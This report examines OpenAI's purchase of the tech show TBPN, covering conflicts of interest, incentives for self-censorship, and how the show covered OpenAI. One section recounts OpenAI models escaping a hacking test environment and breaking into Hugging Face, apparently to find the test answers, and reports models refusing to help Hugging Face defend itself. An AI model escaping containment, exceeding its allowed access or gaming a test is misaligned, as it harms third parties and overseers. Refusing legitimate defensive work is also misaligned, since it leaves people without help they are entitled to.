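OpenAI had a reasonable point. Readers of a story about a fight between OpenAI and its critics would want to know that one of those critics had helped pay the reporter, and a note at the end is a mild remedy. Tani, too, thought editors should think twice about taking in journalists paid by a group with a point of view on AI.

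The same reasoning applies more strongly to TBPN, because OpenAI owns the whole show and Lehane supervises it. Crosson defended his fellows in almost the same words that Simo used for TBPN, saying that the journalists make the editorial decisions, not the funder. OpenAI did not consider that defense sufficient at NBC, even though the critic's money had passed through Tarbell and the reporter answered to NBC's editors. By the standard it applied to NBC, OpenAI should want a notice of its ownership on every TBPN clip about itself or a competitor.

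The complaint is weaker evidence about Lehane's own office. Tani attributes it to unnamed OpenAI representatives, and Wong still ran communications at the time, so Lehane may never have known about it.

OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that supports local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. The project distributed grants to 31 news organizations, and in July 2026 OpenAI renewed the deal for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft funded a similar package for large city newsrooms, including the Seattle Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Each newsroom received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). In September 2026,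 OpenAI (2026) added a programme for students and teachers at two journalism schools.

These grants mostly pay for AI tools and business staff, whereas Tarbell's fellows write articles about AI. OpenAI can therefore make the grants and object to the fellowships without contradicting itself. The grants still give newsrooms a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and the credits help turn newsrooms into customers.

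At the bottom of the reported price range, OpenAI paid 20 times as much for TBPN as it gave in cash in the 2023 grant. It also got much more control, because Coogan and Hays have to answer Lehane's calls, while an editor in Seattle who takes the grant can ignore them.

### The reporting line in December 2026

Lehane was still chief global affairs officer when his election memo came out on November 2, and there has been no sign since that he has left. On November 3, OpenAI announced that it had hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer. She starts in early December and will take over communications from Lehane. She had turned down the job in the spring, around the time OpenAI bought TBPN.

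TBPN most likely still reports to Lehane, though OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the show will move. Everything-PR's guide listed him as TBPN's supervisor in early November, but it probably just repeated OpenAI's April announcement. A transfer to Hazelbaker would make sense. Hazelbaker's job covers OpenAI's reputation, brand, social media and partnerships, according to Constantin's *Most profound shift of our lifetime* (2026), and the marketing half of the TBPN team's work fits that job better than Lehane's.

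A transfer would do little to remove the conflict of interest. Hazelbaker would have less reason than Lehane to mind a segment about data centres and elections, but at least as much reason to mind one about a security failure, because OpenAI hired her to build public trust. OpenAI could do better by giving her only the marketing work and having the show report to someone whose job does not depend on the company's image.

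Hazelbaker will also report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had taken over day-to-day operations by August, according to Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026). Brockman is a major backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. Lehane helped design it on the model of Fairshake. If TBPN moved from Lehane to Hazelbaker, it would be overseen by an executive who reports to one of the super PAC's main donors.

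Brockman has said that OpenAI should be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027, later than the company planned when it bought the show. By then, Hazelbaker may be the one deciding how to react when Coogan and Hays question OpenAI's revenue.

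## How ownership could change coverage without any orders

Coogan and Hays now have their own reasons to cover OpenAI's revenue less critically, so Lehane or Hazelbaker may never have to react to a segment about it. Most of these reasons follow from the terms of the sale, though some depend on terms that are still secret. They are grounds for expecting softer coverage of OpenAI, but confirming that it softened would require reviewing the broadcasts.

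### Shares in OpenAI

OpenAI has not said how it split the price between cash and shares, and estimates of the price vary. In Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026), the venture capital writer Eric Newcomer put it at around $200 million, and Coogan replied that he didn't think the company would ever comment. *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (Frankel, 2026), a Television Academy feature, gives a reported range of $100 million to $125 million.

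The split matters because a seller who takes cash can stop caring how the buyer does, and a seller who takes shares can't. Suppose the price was $200 million and OpenAI paid $150 million of it in shares. Each 1% change in OpenAI's value would then change the holding by $1.5 million. If Coogan and Hays owned it all in equal parts, that would be $750,000 each. (They were equal partners, but Coogan would not tell Newcomer whether anyone else had put money into TBPN.)

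OpenAI's value often moves by far more than 1%. It was $852 billion when the company bought TBPN, Axios reported. In September OpenAI sought new money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Shares worth $150 million in April would be worth about $246 million at the first target and $220 million at the second, if OpenAI had issued no new shares in between. The cut would have lowered the potential value of the sellers' shares by $26 million, about five times TBPN's advertising revenue in 2025.

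But the hosts can do very little to change OpenAI's value. A 1% drop would be $12.5 billion, and nothing two men say to 70,000 people is likely to cause that. If a harsh segment lowered OpenAI's value by 0.001%, a $150 million holding would lose $1,500, and nobody that rich would soften a review to save that amount.

Shares are more likely to affect what the hosts believe. A man with most of his fortune in OpenAI hopes that its losses are temporary, so he will probably find arguments that they are a little more convincing. He then repeats those arguments sincerely on the air. This effect would be strongest in the months before OpenAI goes public, which the company now expects to do in the first half of 2027.

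The conditions on the shares could matter more than their number. Buyers often let founders keep all their shares only if they stay for several years. If OpenAI did this, a host who got himself fired could lose millions of dollars, a much stronger reason for caution than $1,500.

### From many sponsors to one owner

Before the sale, no single sponsor could do TBPN much harm by leaving. Suppose 25 companies, slightly more than the 22 listed in one episode's notes, had provided the $30 million in revenue that the show expected for 2026, an average of $1.2 million each. If Coogan had mocked one of them and it had cancelled, the show would have lost about 4% of its revenue. Under the plan OpenAI announced in April, the show would no longer have sponsors, and OpenAI would provide all of its funding.

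The old business was not always as balanced as the average suggests. Coogan told Newcomer that when TBPN was tiny, he asked Ramp to pay enough to fund "basically the full operation". Ramp committed to a year, and the hosts promoted it with enormous enthusiasm. Coogan even read Mark Zuckerberg a Ramp advertisement before Zuckerberg came on the show. So TBPN has depended on one company before, and did well. But OpenAI is in the news almost every day, whereas a technology show can go for weeks without having to judge Ramp's software.

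Coogan said in July that about ten sponsors had returned, including Ramp, and that the show was profitable. He described the break as a reset that gave advertisers time to watch the show before deciding whether to believe in its independence. At the old average per sponsor, ten sponsors would bring in $12 million a year.

This weakens the argument about a single payer, though less than it first appears. OpenAI can't easily claim a lack of money when it turns down a request from a unit that makes money. But the sponsors now pay a business that OpenAI owns, so OpenAI can decide how much of their money the show can spend. Before the sale, Coogan and Hays decided that.

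Dropping sponsors would also have left the hosts free to criticise them, for example by saying that Ramp's software is overpriced. With some sponsors back, the hosts have to think about both their sponsors and their owner. They also run advertisements for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Google, which used to advertise Gemini on the show, now has less reason to buy time on a programme its competitor owns.

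Hays once worried about taking far less money than OpenAI paid for TBPN. Abram Brown of The Information recalled asking him in 2025 whether he and Coogan planned to get investors. Hays said they could probably raise $15 million within an hour, but that "it would destroy us". He was presumably thinking of the demands investors make. An owner can make the same demands and has more power to insist on them.

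### Advising the company they cover

Coogan gave Newcomer the fullest account so far of the team's marketing work for OpenAI. After the show ends at 2 p.m., the hosts are available to anyone at the company who wants help. Much of the work concerns Codex and business customers, because the hosts spend their days talking to people who run companies.

Before the sale, TBPN's sponsors each signed up for a year, and the hosts also offered them advice on marketing and podcast distribution, so the dual role is less new than many critics assumed. But TBPN used to offer this help to every advertiser, including Google. Coogan has since said, "We have less sponsors now", and TBPN gives much more of the help to OpenAI.

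Suppose Coogan spends Tuesday helping OpenAI explain to large companies why they should choose Codex, and on Wednesday Anthropic releases a coding tool that is plainly better. If he says so on the air, he contradicts his own pitch and makes work harder for the people he worked with the day before. He might well say it anyway, but he would have a reason to hold back that a reviewer with no stake in Codex would not, and he could easily settle for saying that both tools have their strengths.

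Coogan also thinks the help with marketing will provide "complete justification for the deal". If his managers agree, they will judge the team largely by how well OpenAI's products sell. A host who does excellent interviews but hurts a Codex campaign would then be doing badly at the job his employer cares about most.

Coogan denied that he was coaching Altman. He said such advice "probably filters through the show", and people at OpenAI had read a post he wrote about Steve Jobs as a spokesman. A company can listen to criticism without any sinister motive, but someone who knows his colleagues are listening tends to criticize in the way that helps them most, with a suggestion attached. A viewer deciding whether to buy the product may need blunter criticism.

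### Needing a manager's approval

Coogan and Hays are hard to threaten, but a manager can still influence them through what they want to do next. Coogan told Newcomer that he would like to take the show to the executive gatherings at Davos and Sun Valley, and perhaps put on his own event. He also said that such trips are hard to produce and pay for.

Lehane could influence coverage without threatening anyone. If Coogan knew that the Davos budget was under discussion, that would be enough to affect his decision that morning about whether to spend half an hour on OpenAI's latest security failure, and he might not even notice the connection.

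The other staff, who are less protected, also have more to gain from pleasing OpenAI. A young producer or engineer at TBPN could hope to move to a bigger job at OpenAI. Tyler Cosgrove, who appears on the show, spoke about it at the OpenAI Academy session in May, where one of OpenAI's managers also spoke. Such contacts are normal inside a company, but they make it awkward to help with a segment that embarrasses someone you may want to work for.

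Ambition can also encourage fair coverage. Coogan and Hays will probably leave OpenAI one day, and they will then want an audience that still believes them. That gives them a reason to be fair if they are thinking about the next ten years rather than the next budget.

### Choosing topics and questions

Self-censorship means leaving something out, without being told to, because of what the owner might think or do. The people who make TBPN have many chances to do this, because much of the show consists of the hosts reacting to posts and articles that somebody has to choose.

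On a given morning, the team might have forty possible stories and time for twenty. Suppose one is a former employee's complaint about OpenAI. To run it, the team would have to check the details with unusual care and perhaps face an uncomfortable afternoon with colleagues. Dropping it would be easy, because the team has to drop twenty stories anyway and viewers would be just as happy with a funding round. If the hosts went from running half of such stories to running a third, nobody could identify the day this changed.

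The same thing can happen during an interview. Suppose a host asks an OpenAI executive when the company will make a profit, and she gives a vague answer. He has about a second to decide whether to press her or move on.

Coogan doesn't see all of these choices. On April 2, the hosts told viewers that a producer they called Nick puts together each day's lineup and deals with 99% of the guests. When Newcomer asked whether investors and publicists tried to influence the show, Coogan said such contact rarely reached him because it now "happens through a team". If someone at OpenAI remarked to Nick that a possible guest was unreliable, Coogan might never hear of the guest and could honestly say that nobody had interfered.

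The hosts' usual manner makes self-censorship hard to recognize. Coogan calls it "golden retriever mode", being friendly and answering a bad pitch with a joke. Newcomer recalled that Coogan had steered him away from naming the worst venture capital firm on TBPN. If Coogan avoids such questions about everyone, avoiding them about OpenAI is little evidence of self-censorship.

The hosts agreed with OpenAI about some things before it paid them. They were delighted by its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, at a time when Coogan thought nobody else supported it, so praising those advertisements today is not self-censorship. Better evidence of self-censorship would be if the hosts discussed a kind of bad news when it concerned Google or Anthropic but skipped it when it concerned OpenAI.

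When TBPN's hosts agree about something, one of them sometimes puts on a "steel man" or "straw man" helmet and argues the other side. If they did this whenever they agreed with OpenAI, viewers would hear criticism of the company regardless of how the hosts felt about it.

### Why OpenAI might leave the show alone

Lehane's argument that TBPN is more effective the more independent it is gives OpenAI a reason to resist all of this. Several outside observers also thought that trust was a large part of what OpenAI bought. An essay in Fortune (2026) about HubSpot's experience of buying media companies lists "an audience that trusts them" among TBPN's assets. Digiday attributes the show's value to its guests, because people like Zuckerberg, who rarely talks to the press, speak candidly on it. Semafor expected the sale to put off at least some guests and viewers.

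Newcomer asked Coogan why OpenAI would pay people who were already praising it, when unpaid praise is worth more. Coogan called this a good point, credited it to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and replied that "the value add should outweigh that".

Suppose a viewer thinks a new OpenAI product is equally likely to be good or bad. If an honest host judges both good and bad products correctly 80% of the time, the host's praise raises the viewer's estimate that the product is good from 50% to 80%. A captured host, who always says what the owner wants, praises every OpenAI product, so that praise leaves the estimate at 50%.

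Suppose there are 100 good products and 100 bad ones. The honest host praises 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so 80% of the products he praises are good. The captured host praises all 200, so the viewer learns nothing from his praise. If she thinks she is equally likely to be watching either host, she should expect praise for an average of 90 good products and 60 bad ones, so a praised product has a 60% chance (90 out of 150) of being good. In general, if *c* is the chance that the host is captured, the chance that a praised product is good is (0.8 + 0.2*c*) / (1 + *c*).

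Criticism of OpenAI's products is as informative as ever, because only an honest host would offer it. It lowers the viewer's belief that the product is good to 20%, however suspicious of the host she was. If a captured host always criticizes competitors' products, then praise of those products stays fully informative, while criticism of them becomes less informative the more she suspects the host. The table shows how strongly the viewer believes the product is good after hearing the host.

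| Chance that the host is captured | OpenAI product, praise | OpenAI product, criticism | Rival product, praise | Rival product, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 68% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | never happens | never happens | 50% |

Because OpenAI owns TBPN, the hosts are more persuasive when they say that an OpenAI product is bad or that Gemini is good than when they do what OpenAI might want, which is to praise its products and criticize its competitors'. OpenAI therefore has to accept some criticism if it wants their praise to be believed.

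Praise also makes viewers more suspicious. The captured host praises every OpenAI product and the honest one praises half of them, so after one favourable review the viewer should raise their estimate of the chance of capture from one half to two thirds. One unfavourable review would reduce it to zero.

Viewers should not trust a host just because he sometimes criticizes OpenAI. A clever host who served OpenAI's interests would make fun of an ugly app icon so that people believed him about the company's finances. Altman's cheerful remarks about expecting criticism do OpenAI no harm if the criticism stays at that level. A segment that loses OpenAI a large customer is much stronger evidence of independence than a joke about an icon.

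The calculation also assumes that the viewer knows who owns the show. Coogan told Newcomer that the hosts don't mention the ownership every time OpenAI comes up, though he pointed out that the company appears on the show's ticker. Someone who has never heard of the sale has no reason to suspect capture, and would believe the praise with the full 80% confidence. OpenAI can therefore keep TBPN's praise valuable by protecting the show's independence or by letting people forget who owns it.

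Coogan's answer to viewers' doubts is to bring in someone from outside the show. During a trial involving OpenAI soon after the sale, the hosts invited Mike Isaac of the New York Times to explain what was happening. Viewers have no reason to think Isaac is beholden to OpenAI, but they still have to trust the hosts to invite him when his news is bad for the company.

### When reputation is not enough

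Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) presents a standard economic model of how much the desire for a good reputation restrains a news outlet. People can't directly see whether an outlet is accurate, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Outlets that want to seem accurate therefore slant their reports toward their audience's beliefs, but less so when the audience will soon find out the truth.

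Viewers can check some of TBPN's claims quickly. If Coogan calls Codex the best coding tool available, a programmer can try it against a competitor's that afternoon. Claims that OpenAI will become profitable or is careful about safety may take years to check. The hosts' concern for their reputation should therefore keep their product reviews fairer than their coverage of OpenAI's finances and safety.

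The model also suggests that concern for its reputation won't do much to make TBPN tougher on the AI industry as a whole, because its viewers probably see optimism about AI as a sign of good judgment. They would be quicker to object if the hosts favoured OpenAI over Google, since many viewers use or invest in both.

Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) studies governments that pay the press to keep quiet. If every other newspaper stays silent, the last one can profit from publishing the story alone, so the government has to pay each newspaper what that exclusive would be worth. Silencing the press therefore costs more when there are more newspapers. If the exclusive were worth $1 million, silencing one newspaper would cost $1 million and silencing ten would cost $10 million.

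OpenAI bought one small show in a large market. If the Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI is running out of cash, TBPN can't hide the story by ignoring it, and the hosts would look ridiculous if they tried. Their silence can only hide information that no other outlet has, such as a rumour going around among founders or a candid remark from a guest. The hosts don't chase scoops, so they may not have many such stories, but their connections probably bring them some.

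OpenAI might also decide that stopping a story was worth losing the show. Suppose it paid $200 million for TBPN and would lose all of it by forcing the hosts to drop a segment. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1% fall would cost OpenAI's shareholders $12.5 billion. If dropping the segment had even one chance in 60 of preventing such a fall, the expected saving would exceed the $200 million loss.

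Such occasions should be very rare, because other outlets would usually have the story too. They are most likely when OpenAI is raising money. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $30 billion in October, in what sources called a bridge to its public listing, and no more than $20 billion by December. Months of fair coverage in quieter times would give viewers little evidence of how OpenAI would behave while raising money.

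Lehane's argument also depends on OpenAI having mainly wanted a believable show. Above Avalon's *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass* argues that OpenAI was looking for a way to reach consumers and thought two podcasters with marketing experience could provide one. Coogan's view that the marketing work will justify the deal fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, OpenAI could let TBPN's credibility decline and still get much of what it paid for.

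Omissions pose little risk even to an owner who cares a great deal about credibility. Suppose an honest host, whose judgments are right 80% of the time, tries ten OpenAI products, five good and five bad. On average he will like five of them, four of which are good, and dislike the other five. If he airs only the five favourable reviews, every opinion he broadcasts is sincere, and anyone who checked them would still find him right 80% of the time. But viewers would hear five recommendations and no warnings, and they could discover the problem only by finding out which products he never discussed.

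## How the show has covered OpenAI before and after the sale

This comparison checks whether the hosts have left out bad news about OpenAI. TBPN has made well over 100 shows since April 2, and the comparison uses transcripts from three of them. One transcript covers the opening of the April 2 broadcast. The other two are of Diet TBPN, the 30-minute version that the team cuts from each three-hour show, for a day in May and for July 22. Chapter titles and times for 23 full broadcasts between July 13 and August 14 show some of what the hosts discussed and for how long. The sample is small and includes no broadcasts from September or later.

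### Before the sale

The hosts were friendly with Altman. When he came on the show on February 5, 2026, they jokingly explained to an audience of technology insiders who he was and that his company made ChatGPT, according to TBPN's transcript. The questions they asked him that day, and in an October 2025 interview about Sora, would be a better measure of their independence than the greeting, especially when compared with any interviews since the sale.

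The hosts were friendly with Altman but still discussed bad news about his company. On November 13, 2025, TBPN opened with comments by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, about a possible slowdown in ChatGPT's growth. "The OpenAI show continues," one host said. Another episode covered the uproar over an interview that Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had given to the investor Brad Gerstner.

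The best example is the broadcast of January 16, 2026. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, saying they had manipulated him into giving tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit that they then turned into a business. The hosts spent almost 56 minutes on newly released evidence from the case, according to TBPN's chapter list. They then spent 14 minutes on OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which they liked.

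The hosts were gentler about the industry's politics. In August 2025 the show covered the launch of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman backs. TBPN Digest's *A16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman back $100M 'Leading the Future' pro-AI super PAC* (2025), a summary of the segment, explains in some detail the industry's argument that government review of AI models before release could delay them by years and burden small companies. It has only a phrase about supporters of such reviews, who fear catastrophic accidents. The hosts may have given them more time on the air.

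Before the sale, Hays criticized AI companies mostly for how they presented themselves. In a New Yorker interview quoted by TheWrap, he said he found it "honestly hilarious" when guests boasted on the show about displacing workers. His advice to them was "Say it better." A reporter would have asked the guests how many workers they expected to displace. Hays was thinking like a publicist, which is presumably part of why OpenAI wanted to hire him.

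### How much independence the show had to lose

Critics of the show argued that the sale could hardly make it worse. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, an article for The Nation, that TBPN was known for "puffball interviews". Futrelle also quoted Patrick Redford of Defector, who thought the show's cheerleading had already made it "indistinguishable from marketing".

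Coogan said TBPN was "never in the scoop industry", but hosts who do no reporting still decide whose reporting to discuss and whether to believe it. Coogan told Frankel that he prepares by reading the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, the Economist and various newsletters. If one of them publishes something damaging about OpenAI, he and Hays can discuss it for an hour or leave it out. In January they chose to give Musk's evidence almost an hour.

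The hosts could also become less willing to question a company's plans. Coogan said the show's hardest questions were "a little deeper in the weeds", such as whether a business strategy makes sense. An engineer deciding whether to join OpenAI might learn more from sceptical questions about its strategy than from a heated argument with Altman.

The hosts showed a little of this scepticism on the day of the sale, though on a question that mattered little to OpenAI. About ten minutes after discussing the deal, they turned to a New York Times story about a two-person company on track to sell $1.8 billion of weight-loss drugs and other treatments in a year. Altman had predicted a one-person billion-dollar company and thought he had won a bet about it. According to TBPN's transcript, Hays doubted that this company counted, because the founder had hired his brother, and wondered how much of the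 revenue went on advertising.

### Altman on the witness stand

Musk's case went to trial in the spring, and Altman testified in May. Diet TBPN, the short version of the show, opened with the trial while Altman was still on the stand. That segment had no guest, and the hosts relied on posts from the courtroom by Mike Isaac of the New York Times.

The coverage was unflattering. According to TBPN's transcript, one host told viewers that two former insiders, Mira Murati and Helen Toner, had criticized Altman's leadership and candour under oath. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had testified that he spent a year compiling a 50-page document on Altman's manipulative behaviour. The host said "Brutal" after reading out Isaac's account of the cross-examination, in which Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and whether he always told the truth.

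The show also presented Altman's side. The host reported that OpenAI had begun "to land some punches" on Musk, and that witnesses had described Musk supporting a for-profit OpenAI if he could control it. He also defended Altman over a 2015 remark that AI would probably destroy the world, complaining that people always cut the next sentence, in which Altman said he was starting a nonprofit to work on the problem. His complaint about the misleading clip was fair, and he apparently made it on his own initiative.

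The hosts did not say whether they believed Altman. All the serious criticism came from witnesses, Musk's lawyer or Isaac. This was a sensible way to cover a trial before the verdict, and even the short version included the worst of what the witnesses had said about Altman. But the approach also spared Coogan from giving an opinion of a man he had known for about 13 years and now worked for.

The host asked whether money had influenced Sutskever as a witness. He said Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was probably worth around $7 billion, which would complicate how the judge and jury saw his motives. Nobody in the short version mentioned that OpenAI owned the show.

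### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. A few days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). TBPN's episode titles for July 16, 20 and 21 don't mention the break-in, but we can't infer much about OpenAI's influence from that if the hosts didn't yet know who had caused it. They opened the July 22 show with the break-in and spent about 16 minutes on it.

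In TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science's Golden Age* (2026), Coogan explained clearly and without euphemism what had happened. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software around them, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Coogan also relayed the economist Alex Tabarrok's observation that, ironically, leading American models refused to help Hugging Face because they treated defending against a hack as hacking, so the company turned to a Chinese model.

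He and Tyler Cosgrove, the show's in-house programmer, then debated what the attack meant. Cosgrove, who took the milder view, said OpenAI had told the models to use exploits, so they had used exploits "in the wrong way". He found that much less alarming than a model turning to crime because it was stuck on a maths problem. He thought it might be misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something their makers did not want, but he wanted to see the full instructions first.

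Coogan disagreed. He said a fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee, and a student may take a calculator into an exam but not store the answers in it. He thought OpenAI should at least have told the models not to leave the test environment, and said an airtight environment "seems like a valuable thing". He concluded that it was reasonable to say the attack "went too far". This is the clearest case in the three transcripts of a host criticizing OpenAI in his own words.

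The criticism was mild, though. Coogan blamed the models and the wording of their instructions more than the people who ran the test. In the short version, nobody asked which executive had approved it, whether OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face, or why OpenAI took days to say its models were responsible. Two days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026) reported that people in the industry were pressing the company for answers. Cosgrove had simply expected full reports within a week or two.

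The hosts also praised OpenAI's technology. Hays compared the attack to a five-year-old hacking the Federal Reserve on request, and said anyone would at least be impressed. Coogan reassured viewers that products were very cautious once they got through testing. His example was Codex, which he and Hays help OpenAI market. He said that when he asked it to send him a text message, it had been "very, very careful". He may well have been right about Codex, but viewers who did not know about his marketing role could not tell that he had a reason to praise it.

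The show had opened that day with a song, made with an AI music generator, in which the head of an AI lab begs Washington to regulate him because what he has built is too powerful. The song mocked executives like Altman, and it also made the case for regulation sound silly on a day when OpenAI had given people a good reason to want regulation.

The hosts discussed the attack again on August 6, after OpenAI had published more details, in a segment that TBPN's episode guide lists at just under nine minutes. The next day, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI millions* (Forlini, 2026) treated the attack as a growing problem for the company. TBPN's guide lists no guest from Hugging Face between July 22 and August 14, although such an interview would have suited the show's format. Hugging Face may have declined to come on, or the show's team may never have asked.

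### How much time bad news gets

Another awkward story came in July, when Apple sued OpenAI. The show opened with the lawsuit on July 13 and gave it almost 25 minutes, about as long as the two segments on Hugging Face combined. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, joined the broadcast. On August 4 the hosts spent another four minutes on the case.

The guide gives a rough idea of the balance between good and bad news, though it shows only the first few chapters of each episode, which usually cover the day's news before the guests arrive. In these five weeks, the chapters about two awkward stories, Apple's lawsuit and the Hugging Face attack, total about 53 minutes. That is about three times as long as the chapters about two favourable ones, OpenAI's first device and Astra, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, which total about 17 minutes.

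This makes it unlikely that anyone was keeping bad news about OpenAI off the show altogether. Airtime does not measure tone, because a host can spend 25 minutes defending a company. OpenAI also had an unusually bad summer, so an independent show might have spent even more time on the company's troubles.

The table compares the main events. "Unknown" means that the transcripts and chapter lists don't settle the question.

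| Event | Covered promptly? | Time | Outside voices | Criticism | Ownership mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May | Yes, the same day | Unknown | Isaac's posts | Witnesses' doubts about Altman's honesty | Not in the short version |
| Apple's lawsuit, July | Yes, at the top of the July 13 show | 25 minutes, then 4 | Gurman was a guest that day | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face attack, July | Yes, within days of OpenAI's statement | 16 minutes, then 9 | Posts by Tabarrok and others | Coogan said it "went too far" | Not in the short version |
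| First training pause, August | Probably not, as the show seems to have been on a break | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The August pause and the autumn

On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks and was introducing new security rules because of the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* page. TBPN seems to have been on holiday at the time. Its episode guide ends in mid-August, and an episode from about August 31 is titled "WE'RE BACK".

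That return show is more revealing than the gap. It opened with a settlement by Meta and Tim Cook's last day at Apple. The hosts then spent eight minutes on Jalapeño, a new OpenAI chip, according to the chapter list in TBPN's *Meta Settles Addiction Suits, Tim Cook Signs Off After 15 Years*. None of the news chapters before the first guest is about the pause. The announcement was almost two weeks old by then, and a daily show has good reason to prefer fresh news. The hosts may have mentioned it during their 19 minutes of reactions to posts on X. If they didn't, regular viewers heard about the chip but not about the pause, which was one of the most serious steps OpenAI had taken over safety.

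TBPN's coverage of four later events could not be checked because no transcripts of the relevant broadcasts were found: OpenAI's second training pause, in September; its decision to shelve the model GPT-6.1 Astra; the correction of its reported revenue in October; and Brockman's withdrawn donation to a super PAC. These would be a harder test of the show's independence than the summer's stories. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was dramatic and full of the technical puzzles TBPN's hosts enjoy, whereas an overstated revenue figure is dull and hurts a company that is preparing to sell shares.

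Brockman's donation might be the best test of TBPN's independence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published by Semafor in October, used internal messages to describe the dispute. TBPN had covered the launch of Brockman's super PAC before the sale, so it could hardly call the subject too political or too obscure for its audience. If the hosts then ignored his retreat, that would be a reason for suspicion, though they could have had an innocent reason, such as a busy news day.

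### What viewers hear about the owner

The hosts told viewers about the sale on April 2 and spent about 21 minutes on the news. They read out OpenAI's announcement, including the marketing work and the reporting line to Lehane.

Since then, disclosure has been weaker. Neither the May nor the July short version contains a spoken reminder that OpenAI owns TBPN, although both open with a story about OpenAI. Someone listening on Spotify while driving can't see the ticker that Coogan pointed to. The full broadcasts may have included a reminder that the editors cut, but people who watch only the short version probably need it most.

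The standard description of TBPN's August episodes doesn't say who owns the show. It names the hosts, quotes praise from the New York Times and lists famous guests, including Altman. The notes to the August 13 episode thank 11 sponsors and put OpenAI's Codex last, after companies such as Ramp and Shopify. A newcomer would reasonably conclude that OpenAI was one advertiser among many.

The hosts understand why such connections matter. In the July 22 short version, Hays advised viewers who hear a venture capitalist's opinion about AI to "go to their portfolio page" and check whether the investor had backed a leading lab early. That is good advice, and it applies equally to him. A host could say "OpenAI owns this show" in about two seconds before each story about the company.

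### The Columbia Journalism Review's assessment

Kyle Paoletta made the harshest recent judgment of the coverage in *Autonomous Agents*, published in Columbia Journalism Review on December 7. He wrote that Coogan and Hays's analysis "hews close" to the wishes of the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who want to shape regulation to suit themselves. He called this "hardly surprising", given that OpenAI had bought the show.

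Paoletta also argued that some technology shows had treated the attack on Hugging Face as good for business. His example was a remark by Hays: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem." The remark is not in the short version of the July 22 broadcast, so Hays made it either elsewhere in that broadcast or on another day.

This is true of markets, since people who are afraid of hackers buy security software, and some of it works. But when the fear comes from something TBPN's owner did, looking for the business opportunity moves the conversation away from whether the owner should have prevented it. Hays had another commercial reason to talk this way, since TBPN's sponsors in August included CrowdStrike and Cisco, which both sell security products. He had probably also been thinking like this for years, because startup founders look for problems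 to solve.

Paoletta also describes much the same attitude on podcasts that OpenAI doesn't own. Dwarkesh Patel, a popular interviewer, was more interested in the technical details of the attack than in the public alarm, and compared the agents' organization to that of the army Philip II of Macedon built. The venture capitalists who host *All-In* wondered whether a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI was part of a plot. These shows have similar hosts and audiences to TBPN's, so TBPN might have reacted the same way under any owner.

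Paoletta also says that TBPN's views suit not only OpenAI but also Anthropic, one of its main competitors. That looks more like loyalty to the industry than obedience to an owner. OpenAI may have bought TBPN because the show already held these views, in which case Lehane would have little need to ask for them.

### Why the coverage can't settle the question

Neither soft coverage nor criticism proves whether OpenAI interfered with the show. The hosts were already friendly before the sale, so soft coverage could have continued without interference. Their criticism came when every other outlet was covering the attack on Hugging Face, and a technology show that ignored it would have embarrassed its owner.

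Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI interferes with the show. Hosts under no pressure would almost certainly have criticized the attack at least mildly, say with 95% probability. Hosts under pressure would probably have done so too, to keep their credibility, say with 85% probability. After hearing Coogan say that the attack went too far, the viewer should lower her estimate to about 47%.

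A listener can learn only slightly more from soft coverage. If she expects a gentle segment 70% of the time from free hosts and 90% of the time from pressured ones, hearing one should raise her estimate of the chance that the hosts are pressured from 50% to about 56%. These probabilities are invented, but she can't learn much from any single segment as long as free and pressured hosts would usually behave alike.

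More segments would help only if they allowed a fair comparison. The Musk case is the obvious place to start because the show covered it before and after the sale. The 56 minutes in January come from a full broadcast, while the May transcript is of a 30-minute version, so comparing their lengths would be meaningless. With both full transcripts, one could count how often the hosts gave their own opinion of Altman's conduct to see whether they had become more reluctant to do so.

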